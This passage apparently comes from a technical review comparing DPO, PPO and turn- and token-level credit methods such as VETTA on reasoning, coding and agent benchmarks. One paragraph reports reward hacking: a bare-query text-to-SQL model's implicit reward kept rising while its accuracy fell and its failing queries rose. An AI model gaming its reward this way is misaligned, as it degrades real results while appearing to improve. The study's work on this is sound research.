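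Each response in this example is a single action, so there are no tokens to divide credit between. Xu and colleagues found the same weakness in a small simulation with eight possible responses to each prompt, where DPO raised one response's probability from 0.11 to 0.23 even though that response was not in the data. They also found that DPO improved when the preference data were closer to the model's own outputs. Their PPO also needed careful setup, and worked best with large batches, normalised advantages and a reference model updated slowly towards the policy.

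The study's strongest programming result came from a 34-billion-parameter PPO model, which solved 22.4% of CodeContest problems when allowed 10 submissions chosen from 1,000 samples. The earlier AlphaCode system solved 16.4%, but this comparison doesn't involve DPO.

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* controlled the data more tightly. It trained a 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 model with both methods on five preference datasets, using the same pairs for DPO and for PPO's reward model. The scores below are averages over reasoning and coding benchmarks.

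| Preference data | Reasoning, DPO | Reasoning, PPO | Coding, DPO | Coding, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 47.8 | 47.8 | 42.4 | 46.4 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 50.2 | 49.2 | 45.9 | 46.4 |
| HH-RLHF | 47.6 | 48.6 | 44.2 | 45.9 |
| Nectar | 45.8 | 51.2 | 39.0 | 45.6 |
| UltraFeedback | 50.9 | 52.0 | 45.9 | 47.7 |

PPO outperformed DPO by an average of 1.3 points in reasoning and 2.9 in coding, but most of the reasoning lead came from the Nectar dataset. Across all the benchmarks, PPO's average lead was 0.7 points, and it scored 2.5 points lower than DPO on truthfulness.

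Even when PPO and DPO use the same preference data, PPO differs in having fresh responses and a separate reward model as well as finer credit. With UltraFeedback data, replacing a 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one raised PPO's GSM8K accuracy from 53% to 58%. The models trained with PPO were also much more likely to write out their reasoning on maths problems, which the researchers suggest may explain the gains. Testing the effect of finer credit alone would require running PPO with and without token-level advantages, using the same prompts and reward model.

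### Reasoning gains from response-level preferences

Several studies report large reasoning gains from DPO, even though it applies the same coefficient to every token in a response. In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (2024), each round of training uses preference pairs built from the current model's responses. GSM8K accuracy rose from 55.6% to 81.6%. A majority vote over the starting model's answers reached 70.7%, so repeated sampling alone does not explain the full gain.

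The method adds a fine-tuning loss on the chosen responses. Without this loss, the chosen responses became less likely during training and test accuracy was lower. However, *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) found that adding it reduced accuracy and made the model's outputs less varied. Its best Gemma 7B model, trained in three rounds without the extra loss, scored 83.9% on GSM8K and 51.2% on MATH. The starting model had already gone through three epochs of supervised fine-tuning, which may explain why the results differ.

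Drawing new samples in each round gives DPO some of the self-correction of online training. These results show that response-level credit can work well on problems of this length, though finer credit might have needed fewer samples.

#### Longer responses that help DPO

In *Uncovering the Impact of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) found that DPO was more effective in text-to-SQL, the task of turning a question into a database query, when responses included written reasoning. By the simple noise calculation, the added text should make DPO less effective. They trained ten models of 6.7 to 15 billion parameters, first with bare queries as the target and then with written reasoning before each query. GPT-4o-mini wrote the reasoning for the initial fine-tuning. For DPO, each model sampled its own responses, and the researchers ran the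 queries to see which were correct.

DPO with bare queries made six of the ten models worse, with an average change of −0.2 points. DPO with written reasoning improved all ten, by 0.8 to 4.5 points. The effect persisted when a much weaker model wrote the initial reasoning, so it doesn't seem to depend on imitating GPT-4o-mini.

The bare-query models also showed signs of reward hacking. After DPO, the share of Qwen2.5 7B's queries that failed to run rose from 2.0% to 19.6%, and the model's average implicit reward for its own outputs kept rising while its accuracy fell. With written reasoning, the share of queries that failed to run fell from 7.6% to 5.1%, and the implicit reward levelled off together with accuracy.

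Written reasoning helped most with certain kinds of error, such as incorrect table joins, of which DPO fixed 16% without reasoning and 32% with it. One plausible reason is that the reasoning states which tables to connect before the query begins. Correct and incorrect responses then differ at an explicit decision, and the rest of the response follows from it. Extra tokens of this kind can add useful signal as well as noise, because they let training adjust that decision more directly.

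Liu and colleagues point out that the labels were imperfect because a wrong query can return the right result on a simple database, which rewards faulty reasoning, and a correct query can count as wrong if it takes too long to run.

#### DPO in open model pipelines

Developers of open models have used DPO as one stage in a longer process. In *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), DPO comes before a last stage of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which uses automatic checks and produces the final instruction-following models.

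*Olmo 3* (2025) applies DPO to long reasoning traces. Further supervised fine-tuning on traces from Qwen3 32B made the Olmo 3 reasoning model worse, but using the same traces as chosen responses in DPO, paired with worse rejected responses, gave a useful training signal. This fits the developers' view that the difference in quality within a pair matters more than the quality of either response.

This result shows that a model trained with a response-level preference loss can learn something from long traces that it can't learn by imitation. Because the paired responses differ so much in quality, the model may mainly be learning broad differences between good and bad reasoning, and DPO probably isn't assigning precise credit to individual steps.

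### Agents that act over many turns

In an agent's task, the credit problem is to determine which turns mattered and which tokens mattered within them. Ordinary GRPO gives every token in every turn the same coefficient. As Zhang points out, one wrong tool call in the third turn then gets the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it.

Sampling continuations is also harder for agents. A researcher can feed a partial maths solution back to the model, but an agent's record may not include everything that affects what happens next. Zhang proves that even the sign of an action's credit can be impossible to determine from such a record. Suppose an agent always chooses tool A when a hidden condition holds and tool B when it doesn't, and always succeeds. Nobody can tell from the record whether the other tool would have failed. To find out, one would have to restore the environment to its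 earlier state and try the other tool.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *VETTA*, train a value model with two outputs. One predicts the value before each turn, and the other predicts it before each token. GAE produces an advantage from each, and the policy update combines them:

$$A_{k,j} = A_k^{\text{turn}} + \alpha\left(A_{k,j}^{\text{token}} - \bar A_k^{\text{token}}\right)$$

Here $k$ is the turn, $j$ is the token within it, and $\bar A_k^{\text{token}}$ is the average token advantage in that turn. Subtracting this average means the turn's advantage sets the overall level of credit, while the token advantages only redistribute it within the turn.

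Suppose the failed pens response were one turn with a turn advantage of −0.6, and treat each step as one token. VETTA uses $\lambda = 1$ for tokens, which gives token advantages of −0.6, −0.7 and −0.1, with an average of about −0.47. With $\alpha = 1$, the combined credits are about −0.73, −0.83 and −0.23. The incorrect subtraction is penalised most, but the correct multiplication is penalised almost as much. The final reward cancels when the average is subtracted, so differences between tokens come entirely from the value model's predictions.

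#### Results on four benchmarks

All methods used the same number of attempts per update on Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle) and ScienceWorld (a text simulation of scientific tasks). Sokoban's dense version adds small rewards during the puzzle. The figures are success rates.

| Method | Credit varies by | Sokoban, final reward | Sokoban, dense rewards | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Whole attempt | 28.7% | 60.9% | 38.1% |
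| PPO across turns | Token | 35.4% | 29.2% | 40.6% |
| Turn-PPO | Turn | 78.1% | 78.7% | 50.7% |
| VETTA | Turn and token | 84.9% | 80.7% | 52.2% |

Most of the improvement over GRPO came with turn-level credit. Adding token-level differences brought another 1.5 to 6.8 points, though VETTA also differs from Turn-PPO in the size of its value model and how it clips updates. On ALFWorld's household tasks, VETTA reached 95.5% with a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 94.3% for Turn-PPO. On WebShop, a simulated shopping site, it reached 76.0%, less than a point above the best alternative.

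The paper's error bars come from repeated tests of the same trained model, so they don't show how much the results would vary if training were repeated. This makes the smaller leads uncertain. The tasks also allowed at most 50 turns, and only 15 on Sokoban and WebShop, so they are shorter than the SWE-bench runs Zhang describes.

#### Separating credit from value learning

Chen and colleagues tested the parts of the method on WebShop with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. All versions used the same small value model.

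| Credit in the policy update | Values the value model learned | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Turn plus centred token | Turn and token | 72.8% |
| Turn plus uncentred token | Turn and token | 55.0% |
| Token only | Turn and token | 67.4% |
| Turn only | Turn and token | 59.8% |
| Token only | Token | 44.8% |
| Turn only | Turn | 68.0% |

Centring the token advantages made a difference of 17.8 points, but how the value model was trained mattered even more for token-level credit. With token-only credit, also training the value model to predict turn values raised success from 44.8% to 67.4%, although the policy update did not use those predictions directly. Turn-only credit did better when the value model learned only turn values. The full method beat that version by 4.8 points on 500 test tasks, with one training run each.

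The best weight $\alpha$ for the token differences also depended on the task. Raising $\alpha$ from 1 to 3 increased success on WebShop from 59.7% to 73.8% but reduced it on ALFWorld from 91.9% to 79.8%. The main results use the better setting for each task, so some of VETTA's lead may come from tuning.

A small value model was enough for these tasks. VETTA's value model keeps only the first two of the language model's 28 layers. Compared with a full-depth version, this cut the time for value predictions and updates from 152 to 20 seconds per training step on ALFWorld and from 92 to 8 seconds on WebShop. The two-layer version also had a higher success rate on both.
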